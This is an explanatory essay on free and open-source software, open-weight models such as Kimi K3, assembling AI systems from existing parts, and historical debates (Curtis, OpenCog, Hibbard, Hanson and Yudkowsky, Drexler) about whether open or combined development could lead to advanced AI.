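# Free and open-source software as a route to advanced AI, and the role of collaged software

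## What free, open-source and collaged software are

Free and open-source software is software that anyone may use, study, change and pass on. Its developers often work together over the internet without ever having met. The best-known example, the operating system Linux, runs web servers, supercomputers and Android phones. AI also depends on open-source software, since most of the libraries that do the arithmetic of machine learning are open source. Since 2023, a growing number of companies have also put trained models online for anyone to download. Some people conclude that advanced AI could come out of this shared code and these models, or at least come sooner because of them. Others think only a few rich laboratories can build it. The two groups often use the same words to mean different things, and "free" and "open" cause most of the confusion.

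### Free software, freeware and open source

In 1983 Richard Stallman, then a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, announced GNU, a complete operating system that users would be free to copy and alter. The GNU Project's *What is Free Software?* gives the standard definition. A program is free software if its users have four freedoms: to run the program for any purpose, to study and change it, to redistribute copies, and to distribute modified versions. Studying and changing a program requires its source code, the text that programmers write, but most users receive only the binary, the machine instructions that a compiler produces from that text. The definition does not depend on price. The GNU Project's *Categories of Free and Nonfree Software* gives the example of GNU Ada, a compiler that a company develops and supports for money, although every copy is free software.

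Freeware is nearly the opposite of free software. The word has no agreed definition, according to the GNU Project, but people mostly use it for programs that cost nothing and that users may copy but not modify, and whose makers don't release the source code. Adobe's Acrobat Reader, for example, is free to download, but only Adobe can fix it.

*What is open source?* recounts that Eric Raymond and other programmers thought the word "free" in "free software" frightened businesses. In the late 1990s they started promoting much the same software under the name "open source". The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) lists ten conditions that a licence must meet. The program must come with its source code, in the form a programmer would prefer for modifying it. The licence may not exclude any person, group or field of work. It must let people sell or give away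 the program as part of a larger collection, and it may not impose terms on the other programs in that collection. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, is open source. Like nearly all open-source programs, it is also free software, so the two movements disagree more about their reasons than about which programs qualify.

A copyleft licence, such as the GNU General Public License, obliges anyone who distributes a modified version to pass on the same freedoms. A permissive licence does not, so a company may take the code, improve it and sell the result as a closed product. Much machine-learning software carries permissive licences, so closed laboratories can build on it without giving anything back. Copyleft can make it harder to combine programs, because merging code under two different copyleft licences is usually illegal, according to the GNU Project.

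### What a trained model adds

People make an ordinary program by writing source code and compiling it into a binary, and compiling often takes minutes. The makers of a language model also write code, which describes the model and the training procedure, but they must then gather an enormous amount of text and other data and run the procedure on thousands of chips for weeks. Training gradually adjusts the weights, the numbers that determine what the model does, until the model predicts its data well. Programmers don't write the weights themselves and can't read them the way they read source code.

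A common rule of thumb gives the training compute, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), as

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights in use at each step and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The six is made up of two operations per weight to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to correct it. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, holds 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them at a time, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Suppose that such a model learns from 15 trillion tokens, the figure that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes from Moonshot for one stage in the training of an earlier model. The formula then gives about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A single chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would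 need some 740 years for that, and ten thousand such chips would need about four weeks. The sum leaves out failed trial runs, later rounds of training and everybody's salary.

Kimi K3, the version from July 2026, is a 1.56-terabyte download according to Willison, so copying it takes about three and a half hours on a one-gigabit connection. Running it is harder, since the weights alone would fill the memory of twenty 80-gigabyte chips. But people who download the weights pay nothing towards the training, so a company that publishes a strong model can give it to people who could never have made one.

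### Open weights and open-source AI

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if its makers keep other parts private. Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3, an open-weight model, lets people use, modify, merge and sell it, with exceptions for large firms. A business that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement before any commercial use if its corporate group takes in more than 20 million dollars in twelve months. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than 20 million dollars in monthly revenue, must display the name "Kimi K3". Willison says the licence does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition, and credits Moonshot with using the term "open weight" in its own materials. The business news service Yicai was less careful and announced the model as "open-source". According to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's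 First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, Moonshot published a technical report and some of its training infrastructure alongside the weights. It kept the training data private, and according to NVIDIA's summary of the model, Moonshot's documentation does not disclose the datasets or how the company collected them.

For users, this is a lot like freeware. They can run the finished product and perhaps pass it on, but they cannot rebuild it. A contributor to *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition [RFC]*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum, offered a thought experiment. If every PostgreSQL binary vanished, anyone with the source code could compile a new one at once. But if every copy of the weights of Llama, a model from Meta, vanished, outsiders could not restore them, because they lack the data and code that produced them. On this view, the weights are the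 binary, and the data and training code together are the source.

Weights are much easier to change than a binary, which weakens the comparison with freeware. Most people adapt a model by fine-tuning it, a short extra round of training on new examples, and hardly anyone would retrain it from scratch for that purpose. If "source" means the form a developer would choose to modify, weights partly qualify. K3's licence also permits modification, which freeware seldom does, so an open-weight model is close to open source in what people may do with it. But fine-tuning does not let an outsider check what the model learned from, trace a fault to the data behind it, or repeat the training with a better method, so the model is still close to freeware in what people can find out from it.

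The Open Source Initiative took a position in its Open Source AI Definition, which reached version 1.0 in October 2024. An AI system is open source if anyone may use, study, modify and share it for any purpose, and if its makers supply three things:

- the parameters, which include the weights;
- the complete code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data;
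- "data information", detailed enough for a skilled person to "build a substantially equivalent system".

Under the last heading, the makers must describe all the training data, including any they cannot share, and say where others can obtain the rest, even for a fee, but they need not provide the data itself. The Open Source Initiative's explanatory notes, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, go slightly further and list all legally shareable data among the necessary parts. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, call the disagreement over sharing data unresolved. They describe one group that regards data as the equivalent of source code, since the weights encode its statistical patterns, and another that points to privacy, consent and copyright.

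Few models meet even the milder standard. None of the sixteen notable releases in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came with the data recipe that the definition asks for. Some models do publish their data. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* page describes a model with open data, code and weights, built by two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre. *Olmo 3*, from the American research institute Ai2, lets users trace the model back to its training data. These models are much smaller than K3. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion weights, a fortieth as many as K3.

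*The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes openness from completeness. Openness refers to the terms on which people may use each piece of a release, and completeness to how many of the pieces the makers release. K3 falls short on both. A model released under a fully open licence but without its data would fall short only on completeness.

### How people build software in the open

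An open-source project lives in a repository, which holds its files and a record of every change, usually on a public site such as GitHub. If a programmer finds that vLLM, a program for running language models, crashes on very long documents, she can make a fork, her own full copy of the repository, and fix the bug there. She then sends the project her proposed change. Automatic tests run on it, and a maintainer, one of the people who decide what enters the project, reads it and accepts it, asks for revisions or rejects it. The maintainers periodically publish the accepted changes in a numbered release.

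Other people then download the release with a package manager. The usual one for Python is pip, and the command "pip install vllm" installs vLLM along with its dependencies, the other components it needs to run. Those have dependencies of their own. Her repair can thus end up in thousands of systems whose owners have never heard of her.

A project's maintainers don't have to accept a contributor's changes. The GNU Project states that the freedom to distribute a modified version gives no right to take part in somebody else's project. If the maintainers refuse, the contributor can publish her fork as a rival, possibly under another name. Contributors are not mostly hobbyists. More than 80% of contributions to Linux come from companies, according to *What is open source?*, and Smith and colleagues note that the French government has invested in the core team behind scikit-learn, a machine-learning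 library with over 3.5 billion downloads.

Models fit this process badly. Thousands of people may fine-tune a published model, and each result is in effect a fork, but there is no routine way to send improvements back for a maintainer to merge, as there is with code. The Open Source Initiative argues that weights alone limit outsiders to "superficial fine-tuning". "Superficial" is harsh, since fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal, but outsiders without the data and training code do have little say in how the next version is made.

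### Collaged software

Collaged software is a working system put together largely from existing pieces that different people made for different purposes. The phrase has no settled technical meaning. Programmers are more likely to say "integration", or "mashup" when the pieces are websites. "Collage" is useful because it draws attention to where the pieces came from.

Collaged software also differs from a modular system designed as a whole in who controls the connections between parts. Both consist of modules, parts that people can replace one at a time. The Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, is highly modular, but its maintainers control how its parts connect. When they change a connection, they can correct every part that uses it at the same time. Someone assembling a collage can't do this, because the pieces arrive with their connections already fixed and their makers may later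 change them for their own reasons. The assembler therefore has to write glue code, which translates between components that nobody built to fit together.

Many systems fall somewhere between the two. GNU's developers planned a whole operating system on the pattern of Unix, then filled gaps with other people's work, including the X Window System for graphics and the typesetting program TeX. Their own kernel was late, so users combined the rest of GNU with Linux, a kernel Linus Torvalds had written separately. The combination has been widely used since the 1990s. It worked largely because both GNU and Linux had followed the Unix pattern.

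An AI assistant that a small team might build today is a clearer case of collage.

| Layer | Piece | Who made it | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical library | PyTorch | Researchers at Facebook, now Meta; a foundation has run it since 2022 | Permissive |
| Inference engine | vLLM | Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, then many companies | Permissive |
| Weights | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Moonshot's own licence |
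| Agent harness | OpenHands | Volunteers, who began it in 2024 as OpenDevin, and later a company | Permissive, for the core |
| Glue code | A few hundred lines | The team itself | Whatever the team likes |

Suppose a user asks the assistant to find out why last month's invoices do not add up. The agent harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. It adds instructions and a list of available tools to the question, then sends everything to the inference engine. The engine splits the text into tokens and runs them through the weights, while PyTorch handles the underlying multiplications on the chips. The model produces text, which may be a request to open a spreadsheet. If so, the harness opens it, adds the contents to the conversation and sends everything back to the engine, repeating the process until the model produces an answer. The glue code connects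 these components to the team's own invoices, passwords and web page.

The parts of this assistant are easy to exchange, although no one planned it as a whole. K3's instructions include two rival engines, vLLM and SGLang, which both accept requests in a format that OpenAI devised for its own paid service. A harness written for OpenAI's closed models can therefore switch to K3 with little more than a new address. TechNode reports that Huawei has also announced support for K3.1 Pro on its own chips, through SGLang and a version of vLLM.

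The layers do not contribute equally. A competent programmer can write a crude replacement for the harness in a day. Without the weights, no remaining part can read an invoice, and the weights are the only layer that a single company made at great expense. Experiments are needed to determine how much ability the assembly adds to what the model already has.

### What "advanced AI" means, and three claims about it

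Advanced AI here means AI that can do most of the intellectual work of skilled people, including AI research, at least as well as they do. The definition covers both a single model and many systems working together, because some people in this dispute expect the latter. Frontier models, the most capable at a given time, already meet this standard in some fields but not in others.

The boldest claim about open development is that it will produce advanced AI before the laboratories do. For this to happen, independent contributors would have to outpace the laboratories in everything advanced AI requires, including training compute if that remains necessary.

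A more modest claim is that open development will catch up later. This can be tested by measuring the lag between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. How to interpret the lag depends on what counts as open. When Moonshot trains a model on its own chips with private data and publishes the weights, the public gains a strong model, but one company built it, rather than many independent people. A short lag for models like K3 is good evidence that capable weights soon become available to everybody, but much weaker evidence that a community could have produced them.

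Finally, open development might speed up whoever reaches advanced AI first, even if that is a closed laboratory. Permissive licences make this easy. This is also the hardest of these claims to measure, because it requires a comparison with a world in which the laboratories had to write their own version of PyTorch. The success of Linux, often cited in support of the boldest claim, fits this one at least as well, because companies wrote most of Linux and use it to run closed products.

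## The view that shared code can lead to advanced AI

The free software movement began in MIT's AI laboratory. Richard Stallman started work there as a programmer in 1971 and also did some AI research. In 1977 he and Gerald Sussman published a method that let a circuit-analysis program find the assumption that had led to a contradiction and withdraw it. The laboratory's programmers had written their own operating system, which anybody there could read and change. This sharing ended in the early 1980s, when Symbolics, a company that made computers for AI programming, hired away most of the programmers, and the laboratory bought a machine whose operating system users were not free to share. Stallman announced GNU in 1983 and resigned a few months later so that MIT could not claim the code.

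Stallman's reasons concerned users' freedom, and he made no forecast about AI. He hoped that free libraries would accumulate into a large collection with no proprietary equal, which would provide building blocks for more free software. Keith Curtis, a former Microsoft programmer, quotes that passage in a chapter on AI that he posted on the blog of the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with the risks of new technology. Curtis went further than Stallman and predicted that free software would soon produce advanced AI.

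### Why volunteers might manage it

Eric Raymond supplied part of the reasoning in his essay "The Cathedral and the Bazaar" (1997). Like most programmers, he had believed that anything as complex as an operating system had to be built by a small group working in seclusion and releasing its work rarely. Linus Torvalds did the reverse with Linux, taking changes from strangers and sometimes releasing more than one version in a day. Raymond thought this worked mostly because of how it dealt with bugs. The person who finds a bug is often not the one who understands it, but with enough users looking at the source code, each bug soon reaches someone who can easily see how to fix it. Raymond successfully tried the method on his own mail program, fetchmail.

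Yochai Benkler, a law professor, gave a more general theory in "Coase's Penguin" (2002) and *The Wealth of Networks* (2006). Economists had long explained that firms exist because it is often cheaper to give an employee orders than to negotiate a contract for every small job. Benkler argued that the internet had made another arrangement practical, which he named commons-based peer production. People choose their own tasks from a common pool, without orders and often without pay. The advantage is that programmers know their own skills and free time better than any manager does.

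Under Benkler's conditions, the work must divide into modules that people can do separately, some of them small enough for a person with an hour to spare, and somebody must be able to combine the results and discard the bad ones with little effort. One of his examples was a NASA project in which tens of thousands of volunteers marked craters on photographs of Mars. The tools must also be widely owned already, as home computers were, and few people own the tools needed to train a leading model.

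### Curtis's argument

Curtis joined Microsoft in 1993 and stayed for over a decade. He first ran Linux a few weeks after leaving, as he recalls in Datamation, and was astonished by how much it could do. His book *After the Software Wars* (2009) has the boldest version of the case for shared code. Laid out as premises, it goes roughly like this:

1. AI is slow because researchers have split into hundreds of separate codebases, many of them closed.
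2. The world already has enough researchers, and fast enough computers.
3. Researchers know in outline what to build, so the rest is engineering.
4. A single free codebase would gather critical mass, with more contributors making it better and a better system drawing in more contributors.
5. Linux and Wikipedia show that large groups of strangers can work this way.

Curtis compared a thousand people writing one encyclopedia together with the same thousand split into groups of five, writing two hundred encyclopedias. He thought AI research looked like the second case. In his *Open Letter to Ray Kurzweil* (2010), addressed to the inventor best known for forecasting when machines will overtake people, he counted more than 200 codebases for computer vision alone, not including closed ones. About five people wrote the program for Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion, and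 IBM then left the code in a vault. Twelve people working part-time wrote the software for Stanley, the Stanford car that won a 2005 race for driverless vehicles, and Curtis could find none of their code online. He wrote that driverless cars would be five years away if vision researchers pooled their work.

The duplication was real, but it is weak evidence of waste. One of Curtis's first readers pointed out that everybody knows how an encyclopedia works, but nobody yet knew how AI would work, so it made sense for many teams to try different things. Two hundred vision programs might each be a different experiment. Curtis replied that many people could describe at a high level how AI would work, and only needed to get together and settle the details.

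Curtis quotes John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, to show that hardware was not the obstacle. McCarthy said in 2004 that the computers of thirty years before were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". This supports Curtis's premise about computers but contradicts his premise that the rest is engineering.

Kurzweil agreed that open source was vital but expected it to coexist with proprietary software, since people still pay for proprietary software. Curtis replied that starvation persists too. His reply is fair, because closed software can survive without being the better way to do research. But we can't conclude from the lack of a shared codebase that one would have succeeded.

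Computer vision improved dramatically a few years later, but not in the way Curtis had in mind. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, trained a neural network on more than a million labelled photographs, using two graphics chips. In that year's ImageNet contest, their program's five guesses missed the right label for about 15% of test pictures, compared with 26% for the runner-up. The team was no bigger than the ones Curtis complained about. It relied on faster chips, a large public dataset and an approach that most vision researchers had not taken seriously. Researchers then converged on a few shared libraries, much as Curtis had wanted, but only after they knew what the libraries needed to do. A Google team under Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanley project, began work on driverless cars in 2009. Its successor, Waymo,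 opened a driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, using closed software.

### OpenCog and Hyperon

Some people tried to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects, as an open-source project. The best known is Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who has worked on AGI since the 1990s. In 2008 his company Novamente published large parts of its program as OpenCog and invited others to build on it.

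*OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes a design centred on the Atomspace, a store of knowledge made of nodes and links. A link can join any number of nodes and can also point to other links. Several programs work on this shared store. Probabilistic Logic Networks draws uncertain conclusions, MOSES evolves short programs and keeps the ones that do a task well, and another component selects the few items in the store that should get attention.

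OpenCog's developers used it, among other things, to run a virtual dog that plays fetch. The store holds the dog's knowledge of balls, walls and praise, each item with a probability and a measure of confidence. If the ball lands behind a wall, the logic component could work out that going round the wall leads to the ball. It could also draw thousands of useless conclusions, so the attention component has to select the few relevant facts. If logic fails, MOSES can search for a sequence of movements that works, and the logic component can then reason about the result. Goertzel uses the term "cognitive synergy" for components helping each other in this way when one gets stuck. He expected general intelligence to come from this interaction, since none of the components has it alone.

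Goertzel and colleagues report that the earlier system, OpenCog, led to research papers and limited practical uses, mainly in language processing and signal analysis. They also report that it was hard to use and scale up, and that when two developers connected it to Torch, a neural-network library, it was much slower than the network it was supposed to work with. On his web page *AGI*, Linas Vepstas, who wrote a central part of OpenCog, calls it the most advanced open-source system for general reasoning. He also describes it as a collection of parts that people can assemble "with some considerable difficulty", and mentions "serious architectural failings".

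As of 2025, OpenCog's GitHub page describes the Atomspace, the store that the system's components were meant to share, as active and supported. But it lists the logic component, the attention component, the original MOSES and the robot software as "fossils", experiments that were educational and fun but "turned out to be unworkable". The interaction of these components was meant to produce intelligence. According to the page's "Help wanted" section, commercial work doesn't pay the bills, and there are far more ideas than time or money.

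Hyperon, the successor, is mostly a new program. Its developers looked at existing graph databases and decided that none suited the Atomspace, so they built their own again. They also wrote a programming language, MeTTa, whose programs are stored in the Atomspace like any other knowledge. If the Atomspace contains the statements that Sam is a frog and Sophia is a robot, a MeTTa query for robots returns Sophia. The query is also an entry that other programs can find, reason about and rewrite. Alexey Potapov, one of the designers, says they did not use Python because the system could not inspect and reason about Python code in the same way.

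SingularityNET, a company that Goertzel heads, released an alpha, or early test, version of Hyperon in November 2025. According to IT Brief Australia's *SingularityNET launches open-source AI platforms to decentralise development* (2025), Goertzel said the Atomspace and MeTTa had become extremely fast and scalable, but the framework still needed work. So after some seventeen years, the open project had a faster foundation on which to begin its experiments. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) records that in September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA, said of GPT-6 Astra, a closed model, that "AGI has arrived", and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought so too. The society, whose conferences had hosted OpenCog's workshops, noted that neither man offered a definition or a test.

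A defender of Curtis could answer that OpenCog never had a fair test because it never reached critical mass. This has some merit, since the Atomspace has only 252 forks on GitHub, far fewer than popular libraries have. But contributors come to software that already does something they need, so a project that must be nearly finished before it is useful will struggle to attract them. OpenCog's developers also split, with Vepstas's group maintaining the old Atomspace while SingularityNET builds the new one, so even the leading project in shared AGI research became two codebases.

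### How many projects were open

OpenCog was one of many open-source projects to build artificial general intelligence. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2017), by Seth Baum, identified 45 active projects in 30 countries and found that most of them published open-source code. The *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, by Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, counted 72 projects in 37 countries and found that about half published open-source code.

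Most of this apparent retreat from openness comes from the later survey's wider search, which also covered GitHub and Crunchbase, a database of companies. Of the 39 projects that survey added, 29 were private corporations. Among the projects from the earlier survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded only one real change in whether a project published its code.

Neither count is much evidence of who was ahead. A project counted as open if it published code, even if no outsiders worked on it, and each project counted once regardless of size. The list includes OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, alongside hobby projects on GitHub, although the largest projects had over a hundred times the staff of the smallest. Most had fewer than about thirty people, so Curtis was right that the field consisted largely of small, separate teams, and this was still true eleven years after his book.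 Most projects were open in 2017, but open projects did not later take the lead.

### The case that open AI would be safer

Some advocates of open development cared more about who would control advanced AI than about how quickly it could be built. Bill Hibbard, in *Open Source AI* (2008), compared the designers of advanced AI to elected officials and company directors, who act on behalf of others and may be tempted to serve themselves. Societies limit that temptation by making such people work in public view. Hibbard reasoned that because advanced AI will affect everybody, its designers act on everybody's behalf, so the public should be able to see the design.

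Hibbard's other main argument was that openness would help people find mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had proposed designing an AI with mathematically provable good intentions towards people. Hibbard doubted that such a proof was possible, because intentions have to take effect in the physical world, about which little can be proved. Without a proof, he argued, the next best thing is for as many intelligent people as possible to search the design for flaws. Any proof would also need open checking, since published proofs often contain errors.

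He recognized that malicious or incompetent people could also use an open design, but he argued that well-meaning people would build better AI first and use it to restrain them. He expected democratic governments to win a race based on an open design because they had more resources than anyone else and progress would be gradual. This prediction has held up poorly. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no large government project in 2020, and companies have led since.

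His answer to the comparison with nuclear weapons is stronger. He argued that secrecy may work for a bomb because a bomb is only good for destruction and the few who control it lose by using it. But a small group with sole control of advanced AI could gain a great deal by using it selfishly. His evidence that openness brings out the best in people, however, came from his own visualisation software for scientists, and he himself called it anecdotal.

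Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, also leaned towards openness, though they admitted that they could not rigorously weigh the arguments for and against it. They quoted Raymond's maxim, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and added that outside theorists can find specific flaws only in a design they can read. They also did not think secrecy would last, because a member of a closed group could defect, its leaders could change, or an outside power could seize the work.

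They weighed this against the risk that terrorists would copy an open project and make something terrible with it. They were somewhat reassured that plenty of dangerous knowledge was already public and terrorists seldom used it, apparently because few of them had the skill to turn it into working machinery. But a capable AI system supplies that skill, so the argument gets weaker as the technology improves.

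The Singularity Institute, which had helped found OpenCog, came to prefer closed development. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* describes a poll of experts at a 2009 conference, who reached no consensus on how likely a bad outcome would be if the first AGI came from an open-source project, the American military or a private company.

Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, still favoured open source but accepted that open code is not enough. If a company trains and runs a system on data that nobody else can see, publishing the code gives the public little protection against central control. His remedy was SingularityNET, a network meant to spread the running of AI systems among many owners. Goertzel was writing about control, but his point also applies to Curtis's forecast. Curtis regarded data mostly as material for testing a vision program, which would need little of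 it when running. If most of a system's ability comes from data and training, even a codebase that everybody shares leaves out the largest part of the work.

### How far Linux is a guide

Linux is the strongest evidence for this view, and existing knowledge of operating systems made it possible. When Torvalds began in 1991, Unix had existed for two decades, and manuals and a published standard set out what each of its functions should do. He also had Minix, a small teaching system modeled on Unix, to work on and learn from.

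Progress was also easy to check. Early on, Torvalds ran GNU's compiler and command shell on his kernel. These programs already ran on other systems, so if they failed on his, he knew to look for the fault in his kernel. A volunteer who wrote code for a network card could compile the kernel on her own computer, restart it and see whether the card worked. If it did, others with that card benefited at once, whatever the state of the rest of Linux.

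Raymond wrote that a crowd can test, correct and improve a program but can hardly originate one. He thought a project needs a program that already runs before it invites others to contribute.

AGI research in 2009 had no equivalent of Unix to copy and no agreed test of progress. Goertzel and Pitt mention a workshop where a dozen AGI experts tried to devise such tests and reached no definite conclusion. A contributor who altered OpenCog's attention component could check that the program still ran, but had no good way to tell whether the system was now closer to general intelligence. Cognitive synergy made progress even harder to judge, because a component that seemed useless alone might prove valuable once the others were good enough, or might never be useful. Curtis's argument was stronger for computer vision than for AI as a whole, because contributors could test whether a program recognised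 a stop sign.

Chess shows how much a test can help. When Curtis posted his chapter, a reader told him that the strongest engine was Rybka, a closed commercial program, and that the open-source Stockfish was catching up. Stockfish later overtook the commercial engines. Since 2013 its developers have used volunteers' computers to play each changed version against the existing one, often for tens of thousands of games. They accept a change meant to strengthen the program only if the results show that it does, so strangers can contribute without anyone having to trust their judgement. In 2020 Stockfish also adopted a type of neural network that Yu Nasu had devised for shogi, or Japanese chess, which is the sort of borrowing Curtis hoped for.

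AI research as a whole has since moved some way towards the position Linux was in. Developers can measure a language model by how well it predicts text and by its scores on public tests, and they can see from the laboratories' models what is achievable. But this makes Linux a precedent for catching up, because it reproduced a twenty-year-old design, though it did so very well. Testing also remains far more expensive than it was for Torvalds's volunteers, who needed only a home computer. The effect of a new idea on a leading model may not be clear until somebody has trained a large one.

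## The view that advanced AI will be assembled from many parts

Curtis and Goertzel wanted researchers to gather around a shared open codebase. Others expect general ability to come from combining many separately built systems, whoever owns them. The parts could include free libraries as well as commercial services, such as a translation service that charges by the word. Advanced AI could therefore be built this way and still be closed, since one company might own all the parts or be the best at combining them.

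### The debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky

In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated the future of AI with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who hoped for provably well-meaning AI. Yudkowsky's institute published their blog posts in 2013 as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" refers to an AI improving itself so quickly, within weeks or even hours, that it becomes far more capable than everything else. Yudkowsky thought this was likely. Hanson expected many systems and their owners to improve together. Much of the argument was therefore about whether AIs could share what they learned.

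Hanson started with Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart planned for the team to keep using its own tools to build better ones. Hanson thought that if runaway improvement were easy, this team should have managed it. Instead, it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users.

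In a post called "I Heart Cyc", Hanson praised Cyc, a project Douglas Lenat had started in 1984 to give computers common sense by writing it down. A fact such as "Bob works as an engineer" becomes a link between an entry for Bob and an entry for engineers, and a reasoning program draws conclusions from chains of such links. Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that the work had taken a person-century so far and that his staff had written about a million of these statements by hand. Lenat believed that AIs learned slowly because they knew so little. Hanson found this plausible and expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge even if their designs were quite different.

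Yudkowsky thought there was almost no knowledge in Cyc to import. He proposed replacing every English name in a program with a random string of letters and seeing what the program could still do. Deep Blue would play chess just as well. Cyc might still be able to count, but nothing in it would connect the string that replaced "engineer" to actual engineers.

He also argued that AIs with different designs could not trade what they knew. If two AIs see an apple for the first time, each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it, so neither can simply copy the other's ideas, even if both run the same code. Different designs make copying much harder. Yudkowsky pointed out that programmers in 2008 had each new AI learn from raw examples, starting from scratch, instead of buying ready-made knowledge for it. He expected improvements in an AI's code to be equally hard to pass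 on, so they would stay with the AI that made them and compound there. He allowed an exception for AIs that programmers deliberately built alike.

Yudkowsky also doubted that narrow AIs would match people as a group without any of them doing so alone. Research in biology, for instance, requires forming hypotheses and planning far ahead, and a system that could do both could learn many other jobs. He compared an AI with only one such skill to an economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs.

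Hanson replied in "Shared AI Wins" that most technologies begin in a confusing variety of styles, as cars did when some ran on steam, and then settle on a few. He thought AI designs were incompatible because the field was young and researchers cared more about publishing papers than about building real systems. He expected that once standards emerged, groups that shared improvements would beat people who started from scratch. He called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right mathematical design could produce human-level intelligence, and thought an AI would have to inherit large amounts of human knowledge.

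The next day, in "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", Yudkowsky listed popular plans for building AI without understanding intelligence. One was to buy a supercomputer as fast as the brain and run the best neural networks on it. Others were to enter enough common-sense facts, or to wait for the internet to become so complex that intelligence emerged from it. He granted that such a plan might work, but saw no reason to expect success from people who could not explain how their pieces would produce intelligence. Hanson answered that some systems are just a mass of details that people have to master.

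### How their predictions have fared

Yudkowsky was right about Cyc. Hanson had predicted that AIs able to use Cyc would arrive well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing, but Davis, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, notes that language models seem to have clearly falsified this. They also count against the "pure fantasy" remark, since their makers feed enormous amounts of text into a fairly simple design. But that text contains much of the human knowledge that Hanson correctly said an AI would have to inherit, although he was wrong that somebody would have to write it out in logic first.

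Hanson's view of shared designs has held up better than Yudkowsky's. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review by the blogger 1a3orn, points out that AI researchers had largely converged on one kind of neural network, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. An improvement to the transformer can help with speech, images and text. The shared design also lets an engine such as vLLM run models from many makers. Secrecy now hinders the spread of improvements more than incompatible designs do. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, for example, did not give the model's size or explain how the company trained it.

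It is harder to say who was right about AIs trading what they have learned. 1a3orn also awards this point to Hanson, because people routinely reuse parts of trained networks and can even average the weights of two image models that share a common ancestor. Commenters on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* disagreed, and one argued that two language models can barely improve each other except by training on each other's output. Yudkowsky had made an exception for AIs built alike, so merging similar models doesn't refute him. But he expected AIs to need a special language for sharing knowledge, and ordinary language has turned out to work. One model can write an explanation or a program that a model with a completely different design can read. This passes on far less than copying the weights would, but it is enough for models to divide up a job.

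1a3orn also sides with Hanson on hardware. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008 could run a mind about as smart as a person's, but Kimi K3's weights alone would fill twenty large chips.

Yudkowsky's prediction about narrow AIs matters most for the idea of assembly, and it has held up well. The leading systems of 2026 are single models that write programs, translate and do mathematics. Specialised programs such as Stockfish still beat them at particular tasks, but Yudkowsky had allowed for this, using Deep Blue as an example. No AI has yet pulled far ahead of all the others within weeks. He expected that to happen once an AI could do AI research by itself, so the fact that the leading companies are currently close does not settle whether he was right.

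### Drexler's AI services

Eric Drexler, an engineer at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a different kind of runaway improvement. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he objected to picturing advanced AI as one mind with its own goals. He suggested looking at how people make AI systems, through research and development, and at the tasks the systems perform, which he called services.

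His slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, start from the premise that AI automates tasks. Research and development consists of tasks, so AI can automate those too, which speeds up the creation of more AI. Eventually the services cover nearly everything people can do, including developing new services. Drexler regarded this last ability as equivalent to general intelligence, because if no existing service can do a job, the development services can build one that does.

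Suppose a hospital needs a translator for a language with few speakers. One service gathers texts, another chooses a network design, and others train the network, test it on doctors' notes and monitor it for mistakes once it is in use. None of these services needs knowledge of the whole project or a goal beyond its own task. If somebody then improves the training service, every later product benefits, including the next version of the service that chooses designs. Improvements lead to further improvements, as in Yudkowsky's scenario, but no program has to rewrite itself. Drexler argued that people could guide and monitor this process from outside without slowing the basic research.

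Drexler meant the model partly as a description of how AI was developing and partly as advice. He thought a single, all-purpose agent could do little that a full set of services could not, and would be harder to control. He also warned that the services could make such an agent easier to build. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), by a blogger who had discussed the model with him several times, called the ideas important but was sceptical of many of the conclusions.

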